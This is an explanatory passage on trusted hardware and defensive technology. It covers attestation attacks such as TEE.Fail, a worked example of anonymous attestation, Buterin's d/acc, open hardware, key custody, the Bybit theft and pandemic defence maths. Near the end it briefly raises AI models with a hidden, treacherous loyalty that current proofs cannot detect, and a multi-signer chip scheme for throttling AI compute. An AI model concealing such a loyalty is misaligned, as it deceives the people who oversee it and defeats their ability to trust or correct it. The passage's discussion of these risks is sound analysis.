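A weak point is that users must trust Intel's chip to protect its secrets, even from the server's owner. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.Fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract attestation keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* concludes that attestation works best on devices the user owns, such as a security key on a key ring, and cannot reliably defeat a determined operator with physical access. Signal limits the possible damage by using the chip for contact lists, so someone who broke its protection might learn whom people know but could not read their messages.

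### Genuine but anonymous

Attestation by users creates a privacy problem. If a chip signed every statement with the same key, websites could use that key to track the chip's owner across the web. Direct anonymous attestation, which three cryptographers published in 2004 and the Trusted Computing Group adopted, proves that a chip is genuine without identifying it.

The chip chooses a secret number f, and its maker signs f without seeing it. As with a personhood credential, each website receives a different pseudonym and cannot match it with another site's. The chip computes the pseudonym from a number b, derived from the site's name:

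N = b^f mod p,

where p is a large prime number. With toy values of p = 23 and f = 7, a site with b = 2 receives 13 and a site with b = 3 receives 2. The chip then proves that it knows f without revealing it:

- The chip picks a random number r and sends t = b^r mod p. With b = 2 and r = 4, t is 16.
- The site replies with a random number c, such as 3.
- The chip returns s = r + c·f, reduced by 11s in this example. That is 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.
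- The site checks that b^s equals t · N^c mod p. Here 2^3 = 8, and 16 · 13^3 also leaves 8 when divided by 23.

The random r hides f, so the site learns nothing it could use elsewhere. A longer proof of the same type shows that the maker has signed f, without revealing the signature. If thieves extract f from a chip and publish it, every site can compute the matching pseudonym and reject it. If they keep f secret, a site may notice only that one pseudonym is used suspiciously often.

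Few services use the method, partly because there is a simpler one. Makers of security keys often put the same attestation key in at least 100,000 devices, so that it identifies only the batch. But if one device leaks the key, none of the others can use it to prove they are genuine. Both methods still let a site demand approved software. An owner override would let people get past that demand, whereas anonymous attestation only stops the site from learning who they are.

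### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, calls for faster work on technologies that help defence more than attack without giving more power to a central authority. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

Buterin sees security and avoiding centralized power as connected. When defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves and people can disagree safely. He expects easy attack to lead to fighting until the strongest party rules, or to a protector who offers safety and then stays in charge. He also considers central control dangerous in itself, because nobody can escape the centre's mistakes. His examples include the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

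Buterin argues that people can't rely on computers for medicine, voting or money unless outsiders can inspect the whole system, down to the chip. If only the software is open, a hidden function in the processor can defeat every proof and log built on it.

Open designs are not enough to make hardware trustworthy. In *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem*, the engineer Andrew Huang recalls building an open laptop, Novena, and finding that no modern computer starts without some closed firmware. To guard against a dishonest factory, Huang later built a pocket device around a chip whose circuits the owner can configure. A factory trying to sabotage the device would not know where the sensitive circuits would be.

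Open hardware is much slower than closed hardware. Huang's device runs at about 100 megahertz, perhaps a thirtieth of a laptop's clock speed. *Trust Everything* says that fully open manufacturing methods are about 20 years behind closed ones, though partly open designs such as OpenTitan are advancing faster. A slow open chip would be fast enough to guard a signing key or count votes, but not to run a leading AI model. The computers where power is most concentrated are therefore likely to stay closed the longest.

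### Would people build it and use it?

The programme depends on builders choosing defensive projects even when other work pays better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that this attitude would have to outlast its founders by generations, and that incentives usually shape culture. AI makes the choice harder because a model that can prove a program safe can usually also find ways to break an unsafe one, so the model helps attackers too, even though its proofs help only defenders.

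Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI system hacks their machines and uses them to do catastrophic damage. This resembles Varian's legal standard of care, and it would push every owner to improve security without requiring them to use a particular product. But a small hospital might have to pay for a flaw that only its supplier could have fixed, so the law would have to make suppliers share the cost.

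People also have to look after their own secrets. By common estimates, owners have permanently lost more than a tenth of all bitcoins, mostly by losing keys. Apple requires users of Advanced Data Protection to set up a recovery key or a trusted contact, because it can't restore their data itself. Splitting a key among friends helps owners recover it if they lose it, and threshold signing can protect organisations against a single thief.

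Neither does much against deception. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that needed several people to approve each large transfer. The hackers altered the web page that the approvers used, so they all saw a routine payment but signed a different one. An advantage of having an intermediary such as a bank is that it can often stop or reverse a suspicious transfer. Designers can provide part of this protection with a compulsory delay on large payments, during which the owner can cancel.

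### Threats with no known decentralized defence

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for d/acc, because one person's carelessness or malice can endanger everybody. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop with air filters, pocket virus detectors and masks, and without compulsion. Suppose each infected person would normally infect R0 others, filters remove a share a of transmission, and a share u of people take precautions that prevent a share v of the infections they would cause. Each infected person then infects

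R = R0 · (1 − a) · (1 − u·v)

others, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. With a = 40%, u = 60% and v = 80%, a virus with an R0 of 3 falls to 0.94 and dies out. One with an R0 of 8 falls only to 2.5 and keeps spreading. These defences are well worth having, since they also work against natural diseases, but a designer could aim for a pathogen that overwhelms them.

Prevention then depends on controlling access to dangerous material. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. This is another weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check. Governments could require every company to check without choosing one to approve all orders.

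There is also no known decentralized way to stop a rich and determined group from training a dangerous AI model, or to recall one whose weights are public. Formal proofs and safer programming languages can limit the harm such a model does to computers, but they can't stop it from helping someone build a weapon. They can't reveal a model's hidden loyalty either, because nobody knows how to write a specification that separates a loyal model from a treacherous one.

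Critics told Buterin that superintelligent AI might arrive within about six years, too soon for his defences to be ready. For that case, he accepts central control similar to a governed chip. Industrial AI hardware would need new signatures every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two during an emergency. The signatures would work for every device or none, so the signers could not cut off one country or company. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips within a week by refusing to sign.
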